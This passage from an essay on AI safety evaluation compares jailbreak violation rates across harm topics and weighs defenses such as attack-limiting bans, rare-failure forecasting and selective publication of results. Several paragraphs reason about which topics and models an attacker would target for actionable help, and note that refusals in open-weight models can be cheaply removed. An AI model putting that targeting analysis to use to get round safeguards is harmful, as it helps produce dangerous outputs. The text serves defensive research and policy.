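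Protection can also be uneven within a topic. AISI found that models directly answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on topics with safeguards. An attacker who needs one of those answers can get it no matter how well the rest of the topic is protected.

A determined attacker has less reason to look for weak topics in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove much of its refusal behavior on every topic.

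### The most frequent failures may not be the most useful

A violation rate counts an insult and a set of working instructions equally. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Who Judges the Judges?*, using a Chinese benchmark called C-SafeQA. They tested four large Chinese models on 538 plain prompts and 8,877 altered ones. Violation rates were 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain prompts and 11.68% to 30.05% on the altered ones.

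They also recorded how often a response gave harmful help of medium or high practical value. Here are the results for the altered prompts, averaged over the four models:

| Topic | Violation rate | Rate of actionable violations |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.59% | 11.33% |
| Sexual and vulgar content | 23.03% | 11.68% |
| Violence and terrorism | 20.87% | 7.71% |
| Religious and cult-related content | 20.60% | 10.95% |
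| Unethical content | 19.82% | 8.14% |
| Risks to minors | 18.58% | 12.12% |
| Illegal activities | 18.27% | 13.28% |

Of the seven topics, illegal activities had the lowest violation rate but the largest share of violations that were actionable. Nearly three-quarters of its violations gave practical help, compared with a little over a third for violence and terrorism. An attacker who wants usable help would therefore do best with illegal activities, while the topics with the highest violation rates would be better for getting something offensive.

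The ranking depends on one company's policy, which counts a response that makes smoking sound attractive as unsafe. It also depends on labels that came mostly from other models, with experts checking a sample. Seven automated judges disagreed with these labels much more on altered prompts than on plain ones. They disagreed most on "other" and on sexual content, the two topics with the highest violation rates, so uncertain labels may explain part of their higher rates. The topics also differ by only a few points. The safer conclusion is that a low violation rate doesn't show that a topic's failures are harmless.

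### What defenders can do about it

A developer should rank weak topics by how much harm an attacker could do with the answers, as well as by violation rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar framework for jailbreaks, which rates each one by what it enables an attacker to do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

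The developer should also test each topic under attack, because good results on plain requests may not carry over. Small tests can miss rare failures. If a model fails on 0.01% of requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a million real requests would produce about 100 failures. To predict such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each request's chance of producing a bad output, then use the highest chances in a small sample to predict the highest in a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. A developer could make such a forecast for each topic.

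Limiting the number of tries can help as much as improving the model. When success is rare, cutting an attacker's tries by nine-tenths does about as much good as cutting the violation rate by nine-tenths. Banning accounts is more effective still. Suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned, and the attacker can't open another account:

chance of succeeding before a ban = p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

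This chance is about 17% with a violation rate of 1%, and 2% with a rate of 0.1%, no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. Without bans, both chances would approach 100% under the same assumptions. Bans therefore preserve much of the value of a low violation rate, though less of it if attackers can easily open new accounts.

Developers also depend on outsiders to report weaknesses. AI Frontiers argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report them, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes, with rewards for finding ways to get weapons-related outputs. Weaknesses on less alarming topics, such as fraud, may go unreported for longer because nobody pays for the reports.

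### Whether to publish results by topic

Publishing results by topic helps customers choose a suitable model and puts pressure on companies to fix weak topics, but it could also help attackers choose a target. One model's results across topics are most useful to someone who wants any harmful output, while a comparison of many models on one topic is most useful to someone who needs specific help. An average over several models, like the MLCommons table, is of little use to either attacker.

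Maple and colleagues withhold the results for each model on each topic. They don't want to publish such sensitive figures without margins of error, which their judges can't yet support. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the models, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and specialized knowledge is what attackers lack. But they plan to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them the results would help organizations that respond to such abuse.

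Gray Swan, by contrast, publishes each model's results on chemical and biological weapons but keeps the test prompts private. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those on biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7% and 6.2%. An attacker could use these figures to choose a model, but a determined one could learn much the same by trying both. Customers and regulators can't easily run such tests themselves, so they have more to gain from the figures than attackers do.

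For most topics, I would publish each model's rates with margins of error and keep the prompts and attack details private. The case for withholding the rates too is strongest when a severe weakness is new and the company can still fix it. A short delay keeps the information from attackers while it is most useful to them, and the company can publish the old and new rates together after the fix. A delay achieves less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.
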